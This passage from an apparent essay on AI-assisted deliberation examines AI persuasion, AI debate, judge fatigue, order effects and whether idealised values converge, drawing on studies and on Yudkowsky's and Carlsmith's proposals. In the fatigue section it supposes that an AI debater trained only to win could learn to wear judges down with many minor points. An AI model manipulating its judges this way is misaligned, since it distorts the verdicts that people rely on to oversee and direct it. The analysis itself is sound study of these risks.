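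Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared this kind of influence with pressure from other people. The study had 165 participants in Russia. Some judged 18 dilemmas alone. Others joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer to each dilemma, and answered after four of the actors had spoken. The rest answered after hearing what they believed was an AI system but was actually a member of the research team playing recordings in a synthetic voice. One group heard only an answer, and another also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

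The supposed AI had more influence when it gave reasons than when it did not (d = 0.80), and with reasons it had about as much influence as the group of actors. But the kind of influence seems to have differed. After participants heard the actors, 56 per cent of the answers they gave aloud differed from the answers they wrote down privately, compared with under 3 per cent after they heard the AI give reasons. People went along with the group in public and kept their own opinion, but they apparently accepted the AI's reasons, at least until the session ended. Private ballots meant to protect a panel from social pressure would therefore not protect it from the influence of an AI's reasons.

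The result needs caution because the paper is inconsistent about what it measured. It uses the answers of people who judged alone as the baseline, but treats closeness to the "predicted" answers as a sign of conformity. It also describes the AI's answers as duty-based, although one of the sample justifications is that an option saves more lives. The gap between spoken and written answers is more trustworthy because it does not depend on these details.

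The strongest evidence on AI's persuasive power comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament, even when the human experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win a £1,000 bonus. In a test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising donations to Save the Children.

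Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the quantity of information it supplies. Coached experts could match the AI when it was limited to human typing speed and message length. In a debate about values, an AI can draw on far more true considerations than a human can, so it has more freedom to choose the ones that favour its side. Irving and Askell's plan to study AI debate by having people debate before a human judge could therefore underestimate the effect, since human debaters would supply less material. But if speed and length account for most of the advantage, designers can remove much of it by giving both sides a strict word limit.

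### Whether debate cures selection

One remedy for a one-sided adviser is to add a second who argues the other side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people who judged factual claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones. In some sessions, two GPT-4o debaters argued for opposite answers. In the others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer that was correct half the time. Both formats lasted three rounds, and the judges could ask questions.

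Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single adviser. Debate's ten-point advantage in final accuracy came mainly from judges with mainstream views, who were 15 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Sceptical judges were five points more accurate with debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

The sessions with one adviser also show how much selection can matter when there is a right answer. Calculated from the session counts that Rahman and colleagues give, judges ended up correct about 84 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the correct answer, and about 37 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Judges in the two situations had been about equally accurate beforehand. By Demaree-Cotton's subtraction, the adviser's randomly assigned side determined at least 46 in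 every 100 final answers. Debate removes this source of chance because both sides are always argued.

Debate also made judges less likely to change their minds. Mainstream judges switched answers in 24 per cent of debates and 38 per cent of sessions with a single adviser. They abandoned a correct answer in 9 per cent of all debates and 23 per cent of all single-adviser sessions. Debate might similarly steady judgments about values, but researchers could not check whether this protects correct answers, as they can with factual questions. A steady judge may simply be keeping her first impression.

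Another reason not to assume that the gain in accuracy would carry over is that the COVID-19 debaters could cite scientific sources. Their most common tactic was to present conflicting evidence, so a debater who misreported a study could lose to one who quoted it correctly. In the charter debate, both debaters could describe their own consideration accurately, and no source would settle how to weigh the waste case against the numbers objection.

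Hearing both sides makes a debate more balanced, but two balanced debates can still contain different considerations. Suppose the panel member would give the three arguments for the clause weights of 5, 2 and 1, and the three against it weights of 4, 3 and 3, and adds them up without bias. If she hears all six, she rejects the clause by 10 to 8. If each side makes only its best argument, she endorses it by 5 to 4. If each side makes two arguments, she is undecided at 7 to 7. Her verdict depends on the length of the debate, even though both debaters are honest, speak for equal time and choose their arguments well. The side that speaks last may gain a further advantage.

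Some considerations may never come up, because neither debater gains by raising them. For example, the charter might work better if it protected future people from serious harm without giving them equal weight in everything. A debater for the clause has no reason to offer this compromise, and a debater against it may prefer to attack the clause as it stands. A critique is less limited, since a critic can propose an amendment, but with a single critic the judgment again depends on one selection of considerations. Adding a third system to list what both debaters left out would help, although someone would still have to decide how long the list could be and what to put first.

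A debate may do more to counteract wording, because each side has a reason to restate the facts in its own terms. If one debater talks about the people a policy would save and the other about the people it would leave to die, the judge hears both frames. She might then notice that they describe the same outcome, or she might adopt whichever description she heard first. But both debaters could share a frame that neither wants to question. If the question on the ballot is whether future people should count "as much as" people alive today, both will argue about equality, and the judge may never consider whether a charter for an AI adviser should set such weights at all.

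None of these experiments showed people different honest, two-sided AI debates about the same value question and compared their verdicts. Lyu and colleagues studied moral judgments, but each person heard only one kind of reason. Rahman and colleagues used two-sided debates about factual questions. Carro and colleagues staged debates on moral dilemmas, but a language model judged them. The gap of about 0.9 between the duty and consequence groups is probably larger than two fair debates would produce. The corrected framing effect of 0.22 may be smaller than they would produce, since two debates can differ in their arguments as well as their wording. Even an effect of 0.22 could change a panel's majority on a closely contested clause.

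## What fatigue does to long deliberation

AI systems can keep producing relevant points for as long as the organisers let them, but the judge will get tired. Suppose the panel member spends a whole day on the charter, voting on twenty clauses and reading six speeches about some of them. Fatigue could mean three things here, and the evidence for each is very different.

The first is depleted self-control, which psychologists call ego depletion. On this theory, self-control draws on a limited supply, and people who have used it up give in more easily to their impulses. A depleted judge would fall back on her first reaction to the clause, which the debate was supposed to correct. The cause of the depletion wouldn't matter, so a difficult morning at home could have the same effect as a long debate.

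Fatigue could also make the panel member read the sixth speech less carefully than the first, so a consideration would count for less because it came late.

Finally, fatigue could mean that she drifts towards the default, the option that takes effect if she does nothing more, or that takes the least work. She might follow every argument and still not want the trouble of choosing something else, or she might stop asking questions and vote.

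These effects could help different sides. If her first reaction is against the clause and its supporter speaks first, depletion helps the opponent and inattention helps the supporter. A drift towards the default helps whichever side the organisers' procedure favours.

### The parole rulings

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, in three sessions separated by food breaks. The approval rate fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to its earlier level after a break.

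Danziger and colleagues suggested that making decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusals did take less work, averaging 5.2 minutes and 47 written words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favourable rulings. Nearly half of the refusals were postponements, which also left the prisoner's situation unchanged.

When the analysis included both the number of cases already heard in the session and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases predicted refusals. The two measures rise together, so this only weakly suggests that making decisions is more tiring than spending time in session. If so, voting on twenty clauses would tire the panel member more than a long debate followed by one vote.

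The conclusion holds only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined 227 further decisions and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including three attorneys and a judge. They found that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded 15 per cent of the time, and prisoners with a lawyer 35 per cent.

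On these figures, legal representation alone could not produce the whole pattern, because the success rate would then stay between 15 and 35 per cent whatever the order of cases. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for representation. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline became smaller.

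Glöckner showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar decline. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, 36 per cent of which deserved a favourable ruling, and a judge who decided every one correctly. She worked in sessions of up to an hour and took her break when the next case looked too long to finish in time. Favourable rulings take longer, so she put off a disproportionate share of the deserving cases. With five minutes left, she could still start 12 per cent of the deserving cases and 46 per cent of the others, so only about 13 per cent of the cases she could start would succeed. The cases she had put off then came first in the next session and raised the rate of favourable rulings at its start.

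The simulated rate started at about 45 per cent, though, and postponed cases do not easily explain why the real judges were so lenient first thing in the morning. The simulated judge also needed some idea of how long the next case would take, whereas Danziger and colleagues say that the real judges knew nothing about it in advance. Without that information, the simulated rate fell by only about 15 percentage points, and only when Glöckner discarded the last 5 per cent of cases in each session, as the original study had. Scheduling could therefore explain much of the original decline, but probably not all of it.

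Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, tested both criticisms on 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study. The share of prisoners released fell from about 60 to around 30 per cent, roughly half the original drop. After adjustments for the prisoner's record, legal representation and other factors, each later place in a session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

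Prisoners without lawyers tended to come later in a session, but Meier and colleagues still found the decline when they looked separately at prisoners with and without lawyers. Case length barely varied with position in the session, whereas cases at the start should have been longer if judges had been putting off long ones until after a break. Leaving out the last three cases of each session made the decline smaller but did not remove it.

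This does not settle the dispute. The authors kept only about a third of the 2,360 cases they had collected, and they agreed with the courts not to share the data, so others cannot easily check the analysis. Officials told the authors that the prison service set the order at random, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier interviews. Still, a decline of 1.4 points per case is much easier to believe than a fall from 65 per cent to almost nothing.

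Even if the decline were real, its cause would be unclear, because hunger or a worsening mood could have the same effect as tiredness from making decisions. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta reanalysed the 2011 data and reproduced the main pattern, but it did not fully fit their formal model of a drift towards the status quo. One difficulty, according to Meier and colleagues, was that judges were more likely to grant parole if they had granted it to the previous prisoner.

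### Self-control in the laboratory

If depleted self-control caused the original decline, its effect would have to be very large. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65 to 5 per cent corresponds to d = 1.96, nearly two standard deviations. He contrasts this with a 2016 replication by Hagger and Chatzisarantis, in which 23 laboratories tested depletion on 2,142 people and found an effect of d = 0.04, not significantly different from zero. Carter and McCullough had analysed earlier experiments, correcting for journals' preference for positive results, and estimated the effect at between −0.10 and 0.25.

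An effect of 0.04 would hardly matter to a panel. If it carried over directly to approval of a clause, it would cut a 54 per cent majority to about 52 per cent. That change is too small to reverse the vote, whereas the corrected framing effect could reverse it. Glöckner allows that real work may exhaust people more than laboratory tasks do. But if only real work produces a noticeable effect, it is hard to tell whether people have run out of self-control or are bored, hungry or short of sleep.

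### Choosing the default after many decisions

The drift towards the default has better support outside the laboratory. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) studied California ballots, on which the same contest appears near the top for some voters and further down for others. This avoids a weakness of the parole research, in which each decision concerns a different prisoner. According to Meier and colleagues' summary, voters were more likely to choose the status quo after making more decisions on the ballot. Voters who find a contest further down may live in places with more local contests, so the comparison still has to allow for differences between places.

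Danziger and colleagues describe a similar pattern among German car buyers, who chose a car's features one after another. Buyers became more likely to accept the manufacturer's default as the sequence went on, particularly after choices with many alternatives. This suggests that a vote on a panel could depend on how demanding the previous vote was, even if the two were unrelated.

Some sequences of decisions show the opposite. Meier and colleagues cite research by Plonsky and others in which asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum to applicants they saw earlier in the day. These judges decided at most five cases a day, which may be too few to tire them, and they may have been comparing each applicant with the one before. A drift towards the default is the best supported of the three kinds of fatigue, but it is probably modest and may need a long run of decisions. The evidence comes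 from people who make many choices, so it applies better to voting on twenty clauses than to hearing one long debate.

### What happens to late arguments

Inattention may matter more in a single long debate, but none of these studies measured whether people give less weight to arguments they hear late. The evidence is indirect. Meier and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse the longer they worked at a single mental task, and studies in which students did worse on tests later in the day. The Polish readers of criminal cases gave more weight to the half they read second, but their summaries were short, so that result is little evidence about the third hour of a debate.

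The belief-adjustment model gives some idea of what inattention could do. In the earlier debate, each side gave three equally strong speeches and the last speaker won. The table shows what happens in that debate if each speech has less effect than the one before.

| Loss of strength from one speech to the next | Final belief if the supporter opens | Final belief if the opponent opens |
|---|---|---|
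| None | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 20 per cent | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 30 per cent | 0.51 | 0.49 |

A moderate loss of attention mostly cancels the advantage of speaking last, and only a larger loss helps the opening speaker. The panel member's verdict could therefore look less dependent on speaking order because she was hardly taking in the later speeches. If her attention falls by 20 per cent with each speech, the sixth has only a third of the strength it would have had if it had come first. An important consideration first raised in that speech will have little influence, whichever side it supports.

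Longer debates let debaters raise more considerations, which should make the verdict depend less on which ones they happen to choose. But the extra considerations come at the end, when tired judges pay less attention, and this limits the benefit.

### A draft is a default

For the parole judges, refusing parole both preserved the status quo and took less work. For the charter, the easier option may not be the one that preserves the status quo. The panel receives a finished draft, and endorsing it may take one click, while rejecting it may mean giving reasons or writing an amendment, so tired members who want to avoid work would tend to endorse it. But if the government's existing rules stay in force until the panel approves new ones, rejecting the draft preserves the status quo, and tired members who want to leave things alone would tend to reject it. The parole rulings cannot show which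 tendency is stronger.

Either way, moving a clause later on the agenda could change the verdict on it, even if the debate about it stayed the same word for word. If the decline of 1.4 points per case applied to the charter, the last of twenty clauses would be about 26 points less likely than the first to get a verdict other than the default. This is a large extrapolation from a result about prisoners, but even a quarter of that effect could decide a close vote. An organiser who wanted easy approval for the clause on future people could make endorsement the default and put the clause last.

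Debaters might also exploit fatigue. The side that the default favours benefits when the judge is tired, and it could tire her by making many true but minor points. An AI system trained only to win might learn to do this without anyone intending it. If endorsement were the default, however, a critic who listed forty faults might leave the panel member more inclined to approve the draft than one who briefly described the worst three.

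A drift towards the default can be hard to tell from real endorsement, because a tired panel member may sincerely believe that she has weighed the clause and approves of it. In the newer parole data, postponements, like refusals, became more common later in a session, although not all of them concerned parole. A tired panel member might also prefer to postpone her decision, but she cannot do so on a two-option ballot, and her vote will look the same as one she cast when fresh.

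## Whether different paths lead to the same values in the end

Tiredness, forgotten reasons and missing considerations all come from having too little time, so path dependence might be a problem only for short deliberations. According to the convergence hypothesis, the panel member would reach the same verdict whichever path she took if she could sleep between sessions and carry on until she had heard every argument about the charter, in every fair wording, as often as she liked. In the earlier notation, each person p has a verdict v such that, on every honest and reasonable path s that goes on long enough, V(p, s) becomes v and stays there.

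Different paths lead to the same values only if a panel member's verdict eventually settles, and settles in the same place on every path. In the belief-adjustment model, the verdict may never settle. Suppose two debaters alternate arguments of strength 0.6 indefinitely, with the supporter opening. One panel member begins close to rejecting the clause (0.1) and another close to endorsing it (0.9). Their starting points make almost no difference after three rounds, when they are at 0.28 and 0.29. But both keep rising to about 0.71 after each supporting speech and falling back to about 0.29 after each reply. Real people presumably stop reacting to a point they have heard fifty times, but they can clearly hear every argument without making up their minds.

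### Reasons to expect convergence

People often want different things only because they believe different things. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there, when it is in box B. In a clear sense he still wants box B, and he will choose it on any path where he eventually looks inside the boxes. If two debates about the charter lead to different verdicts only because each left out some facts, a longer debate would remove the difference in the same way.

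Time would also weaken several causes of order effects. The panel member could write down her own reasons before the first speech, so that reasons she heard later did not crowd them out. She could check her forty answers for conflicts. She could also learn about order effects, notice that she had heard the waste case first, and listen to the debate again in the opposite order. If the experiments on order and wording mostly measured the effects of haste, they are poor evidence of the values she would eventually reach.

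There may also be moral truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If careful reflection tends to find them, different paths should lead to the same values for the same reason that two competent surveyors get the same height for a mountain. This is probably the strongest reason to expect convergence on basic values, but it assumes that such truths exist, which is disputed, and that reflection is good at finding them.

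Yudkowsky uses convergence to say what a very powerful AI should aim for. He calls what a person would choose if they knew better that person's volition. The coherent extrapolated volition of humanity is, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed together. The AI would predict this and act on it where the predictions for different people agreed.

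He introduced three terms for cases where the prediction is unclear:

- Spread means that the result is unpredictable or random, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle means that the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

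Path dependence would show up as spread. If the panel member would endorse equal weight after some long deliberations and reject it after others, the AI could not determine which verdict was her volition. Under Yudkowsky's rule, when spread and muddle are too high, the AI leaves the question pending rather than guessing and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or shuts down safely. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, it should leave the options open.

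He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, he thought the AI might be justified in stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not in filling their lives with them. Later in the essay, he had second thoughts about building such rules into the AI from the start, because they might make a bad first design hard to replace.

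Yudkowsky's proposal therefore depends on some convergence but does not assume that it is complete. He allowed that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard. He was willing to accept any of them that made the world a good place to live in, even if a bird chirping outside the programmers' window had determined which one was reached. He also thought it quite unlikely that there was a single unifying theory of morality to discover, so people would have to settle some questions by choosing an answer.

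That tolerance makes sense if the aim is a good future, but it is less useful for determining whether the panel's endorsement was correct. If a judge could have reached either of two acceptable end points, there was no single right answer to find.

### The fully informed self

Philosophers had already spent years on a related question about individuals. Full-information theories define what is good for a person by what she would want if she were fully informed. Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that these theories are appealing because they make a person's good depend on something in herself. Otherwise, it is unclear why she should take an interest in it.

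In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) builds the theory in steps. The simplest version equates a person's good with whatever she desires, but she may desire a drug without knowing what it will do to her. The next version equates her good with what she would desire if she knew all the facts about the drug. But she might know the facts without understanding them or knowing what living with the result would be like. So the theory has to define her good as what she would desire if she could also understand the information, had experienced all the lives open to her, and could reason correctly about means and ends.

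By the time someone is fully informed, she has become a very different person. A labourer with little schooling might love proving theorems if he were fully informed, but it doesn't follow that theorems would be good for him now. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore treated the informed self as an adviser, and asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's situation.

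All of these theories need the phrase "what she would want if fully informed" to pick out one set of wants. The order objection is that it may pick out several. Velleman (1988) raised it against Richard Brandt's version, in which a person goes through "cognitive psychotherapy" by considering all the available relevant information. She can learn the same facts in different orders and in different ways. For example, she might learn about a famine from a table of deaths, from a film about one family, or from both in either order. If her final wants depend on such details, "full information" does not describe a single person whose wants could define her good.

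Learning what a way of life is like from the inside can change the learner. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, give this as a reason to doubt a defender's possible reply that she will eventually see both the table and the film, in every order, and that the details will then cancel out.

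Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, explains the point by comparing the choice of an ice cream flavour with the choice of a way of life. Someone who chooses liquorice over peach keeps her existing tastes. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop and which to stifle. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. According to Rosati, an adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that she would have no independent personality left with which to prefer either.

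The same could happen to a judge on a smaller scale. Suppose the panel member spends a month with families whose relatives died because a clinic ran out of money, and a month with engineers who design waste stores to last for thousands of years. The first month would somewhat change how she listened in the second. She would end up with the same information in either order, but the order might affect how she judges it.

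### Forgetting between experiences

Sobel considered a possible solution, which crazy88 and a co-author describe in an online essay comparing full-information theories with Yudkowsky's proposal. The informed self lives one possible life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on. Because she remembers no earlier life, the order does not affect her experience of each one. At the end, she regains all the memories and compares the lives.

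A problem arises when the memories return, because remembering a life from a new point of view can be very different from living it. A woman who now remembers a thousand lives may find the satisfactions of a quiet religious one almost unintelligible, although they were complete at the time. Her final judgment would then reflect the point of view the process left her with. The process might also drive her mad. The theory could require her to stay sane, but perhaps no one who stayed sane would be enough like the original person.

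Forgetting also only postpones the problem of order. Once all the memories are back, she has to think about them in some order, and the ones she thinks about first may affect how she sees the others.

Sobel has two further objections. One is that even an ideal self changes over time, so there will be many ideal selves whose advice may conflict, and it seems arbitrary to prefer the one from a particular day. The other is that a self who had experienced perfection might conclude that her ordinary counterpart would be better off dead, much as people can misjudge life with a severe disability by comparing it with the life they had before. That judgment would come from the contrast between two experiences and might be a poor guide to how good the ordinary life is.

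Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general claim that people can value things as they do partly because of the limitations that full information removes. If so, adding information corrects a person's values only up to a point, after which it replaces them.

### How defenders reply

Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories in which the informed self knows everything about her options. A theory could instead be based on what she would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that. He also notes that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an all-knowing adviser leads to difficulties, not that such an adviser is impossible.

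This makes the informed self more believable, but it does little to address the effects of order. Suppose the panel member can absorb at most forty hours of argument and testimony. There are many honest ways to fill that time, and her capacities don't determine which one to use. Requiring less information probably increases the number of possible end points.

Other defenders deny that a person has to live a life to judge it. She can know that a job involves long hours and lonely evenings without having done it, and people often compare lives using this kind of knowledge. These defenders also object that Sobel demands a perfect verdict on every pair of lives. The word "bald" is useful even though some heads are borderline, and a theory of a person's good might likewise be useful even if it leaves some lives unranked. This is a fair reply as long as the unranked cases are few or unimportant.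 But they could include the ones people most need help with, such as how much the living owe to people born in 2500.

The essay by crazy88 and a co-author defends Yudkowsky's proposal on different grounds. Full-information theories try to define a person's good, so a single case they can't answer is a problem for them. Yudkowsky's proposal only has to help an AI find out, well enough, what people value. The authors suggest doing this with a parliament, an idea adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of the same person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would vote on choices and trade votes with one another.

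A parliament avoids the need for amnesia because each member lives only one life, and it gives the members a way to reach a joint decision. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky saw the parliament's appeal as practical, since it seems to give programmers a procedure for turning several possible volitions into one. But no member would have lived all the lives being compared, and if most paths drove the person mad, random selection would produce a parliament of mostly mad members. The authors admit both problems and are also unsure that a parliament answers Sobel's worry about the self who thinks her counterpart would be better off dead.

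The parliament doesn't show that paths converge, either. It adds a rule for combining the results in case they don't, and someone has to choose that rule because the simulations don't establish which one is right. If 60 of 100 simulated panel members endorse equal weight and 40 reject it, equal weight passes under a simple majority but fails under a two-thirds rule.

Shemmer limits what the informed self may recommend. In his example, a fully informed self goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. She now wants her actual self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to convert just because she was told of this wish. Shemmer argues that the informed self should recommend only what the actual self could reasonably accept, meaning that the actual self, or someone she has good reason to trust, could see the justification. A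 warning that the glass contains petrol, not gin, passes this test because the actual self already wants to stay alive.

But the test also excludes a great deal. Someone who has tasted only chocolate ice cream might love vanilla, yet her informed self cannot justify vanilla to her by connecting it with anything she already wants. Shemmer concludes that the only version of Railton's theory that gives determinate and reasonable results no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by a good life. Still, the test is a plausible guide to when different paths will lead to the same values. They are likely to do so when information shows a person how to get what she already wants, and less likely when it gives her something new to want.

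### The same books in a different order

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith restated the order objection in 2021 in a form that applies directly to AI and long reflection. He was arguing against the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. Even if she eventually learned all the same facts, read all the same novels and had all the same experiences, she might arrive at very different values if she went through them in the reverse order.

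In ordinary life, people's values often depend on whom they happen to meet and when. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have read the same books ten years later and disliked them. Carlsmith suggests that a more ideal process of forming values could depend on chance in the same way.

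Another of his examples shows why more information may not help. In it, a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now sees the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would see it as an insight. She already knows what the book would do to her, but she has no standard for deciding which view to trust. More generally, if facts cannot determine what a person should want for its own sake, then having all the facts won't settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake.

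The difficulty remains even if we imagine the panel member's fully informed self without specifying how she got there. There may be many fully informed people she could become in some reasonable way, and they may value different things. Asking which of them she would choose does not help much, because almost any process can produce someone who approves of it.

Carlsmith presented all this as a possibility. He allowed that the order of reading might not matter much, apart from obvious missteps. When a reader pressed him, he called the question empirical and guessed that individuals would be fairly sensitive to where they started. He also thought that diverging idealised versions of himself would agree on some things, for example that hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks.

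The experiments offer only indirect evidence. Order affected even philosophers' ratings of the famous trolley cases, which counts against the idea that familiarity soon removes the effect. Repetition also did not bring together the prices students set for listening to noise. But both experiments were short, and no experiment has followed people through two long, equally complete deliberations in different orders, so it is too early to be confident either way.

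### What a formal model can show

Long deliberation can be described as a search for reflective equilibrium between principles and judgments about cases. Philosophers, including Beisbart, Betz and Brun in 2021, have developed formal models of this process. With exact rules for adjusting principles and judgments, researchers can work out whether every path leads to the same equilibrium.

A toy example based on the charter shows how order can matter even when no case is left out. The panel member considers five cases. Her first reactions to three of them fit the principle that future people count equally, and her first reactions to the other two fit the principle that living people have a prior claim. Whenever she adjusts her views, she adopts the principle that fits more of her current judgments, keeping the one she has if there is a tie. She then changes any judgment that does not fit. After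 her first adjustment, she adjusts again after every new case.

There are 120 possible orders of the five cases, and she hears all five in each. The table shows where she ends up.

| First adjustment | Orders ending in equal weight | Orders ending in a prior claim for the living |
|---|---|---|
| After one case | 72 | 48 |
| After three cases | 84 | 36 |
| After all five cases | 120 | 0 |

If she adjusts her judgments after each case, the first case determines which principle she ends with. She adopts the principle that fits it and reinterprets the second case to match, and from then on her adjusted judgments outweigh each new reaction. Both end points are coherent, and she could not tell that a different order would have led her to the other end point. If she waits until she has heard all the cases before adjusting, she always ends with equal weight, because her first reactions favour it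 by three to two.

Recording her first reactions and counting them all at the end would avoid the problem only if her reaction to each case were the same wherever it came in the sequence. The trolley experiments suggest otherwise, and if so, the record would preserve the effect of order.

The rule for adjusting her views is also a choice. This one gives all five reactions equal weight and lets a principle overrule any reaction that does not fit it. A more cautious rule might let her keep two strong reactions as exceptions, but the principle would be messier. Carlsmith asks how anyone could decide how much weight to give simplicity. In science, a preference for simple theories can be justified if the truth is often simple. If there is no independent truth about values, that justification is missing, and two people could follow the same process of reflection with different settings and both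 be doing it properly.

The figures in the table don't measure how often real people would diverge, because they follow from the three-to-two split and the rule for adjusting. With all five reactions on the same side, every order would end in the same place. A larger model could show which combinations of starting views and rules lead to a single end point, but it would take psychological research to find out whether people resemble any of those combinations. The toy model does show that someone who has heard everything and has no contradictions left could still have ended up with different views.

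### Three possible answers

The convergence hypothesis could be true of all of a person's values, some of them, or almost none. Which of these is true matters to a judge on a citizens' panel, even though she will never get near the end of her reflection.

If all paths lead to the same values in the end, her verdict after one afternoon is an estimate of her final verdict. Two similar panels that disagree about the clause can't both match the verdict their members would finally reach. More time should help, and so should more panels. If each panel matches the final verdict 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three panels will match it 78 per cent of the time. Delay is then quite useful, if the decision can wait.

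If the paths converge on a shared core, they agree about some questions and not others. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, would have the AI act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, for instance, while disagreeing about other matters. This agreement is between people, whereas a judge's own core consists of what she would accept on every path, but the reasoning is similar.

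A shared core of values would be a reason to divide the charter's clause in two. A ban on leaving future people a poisoned water supply probably belongs to the core, since few honest arguments would lead the panel member to permit it. Giving future people equal weight in every decision may well fall outside it. After a single afternoon, she could endorse the ban with some confidence and treat the equal-weight requirement as provisional. Yudkowsky's preference for prohibitions over positive instructions also supports this division, because people usually find it easier to agree on what to avoid.

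If different paths lead to different final verdicts, a short deliberation has no single final verdict to estimate. Three panels could still vote, and if 70 per cent of panels reached one end point, it would win 78 per cent of the time, but the majority would show only which end point was more common. Longer deliberation could correct factual mistakes and might make the panel member surer of her verdict, but it would not bring her closer to an answer that was already hers.

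Since nobody knows whether different paths lead to the same values, some people recommend betting that they do. If the paths converge, a judge who clings to her present view may miss something important, and if they don't, no end point is better than another and she loses nothing by deferring to further reflection. This argument works for someone with no firm view about future people. But a judge who is already convinced that the living must not be sacrificed for the unborn has something to lose, because on some paths further reflection would lead her to give up a conviction she could have kept without being mistaken.

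A partial core seems the most likely of the three. Carlsmith's brick-eaters and Shemmer's glass of petrol are easy cases, where almost any path would lead to the same verdict. But the examples of conversion and the egoist novel make full convergence hard to believe, unless there are moral truths that reflection reliably finds. The size of the core is unknown, and it may or may not include the clause on future people.

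## Whether a path-dependent endorsement still speaks for the person

Suppose the clause on future people lies outside the core. The panel member sincerely endorses it after a fair debate, but she would have rejected it if the same speeches had come in the opposite order. One might argue that her endorsement then cannot show an AI system what she values:

1. An endorsement has authority because it expresses the person's values.
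2. Another path, equally good, would have led her to a different endorsement.
3. Nothing in the person favours one of these paths over the other.
4. So the choice between the two verdicts came from the process and not from her.

### Testing the steps

Step 1 leaves out another kind of authority, which is people's right to decide some matters whatever led them to their decision. *Constructive Alignment* mentions Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. A patient who agrees to surgery after hearing the survival rate has still given consent, and the surgeon may operate. The panel member's vote likewise counts because she is on the panel. But consent to surgery permits only one operation, whereas her endorsement is supposed to show what an AI adviser should aim for in many later decisions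 she will never see, so it matters whether the endorsement expresses her values.

Step 2 is often false. Many verdicts would be the same after any fair debate, and a path that left out an important fact would not be equally good. If the convergence hypothesis is true, step 2 is also false for very long deliberations, though those are impractical for a panel. On close questions, the experiments on order and wording suggest that step 2 is often true. It is hard to confirm for any one person, because she hears only one debate.

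Step 3 is false if the panel member cares how people persuade her. She may know that she gets carried away by principles and want to hear about the costs first. If the organisers ask her and follow her wishes, the path is partly her own choice. Carlsmith pointed out limits to this approach. She may be as torn about procedures as she is about future people. It is also unclear why her wishes about procedure should overrule her other values. If she learns that a procedure would make her give up something she cherishes, she has a reason to doubt the procedure. She could defer to the procedure she would choose after ideal reflection, but she would first have to know which kind of reflection is ideal. Most people probably have no view about speaking order, so step 3 will often be true.

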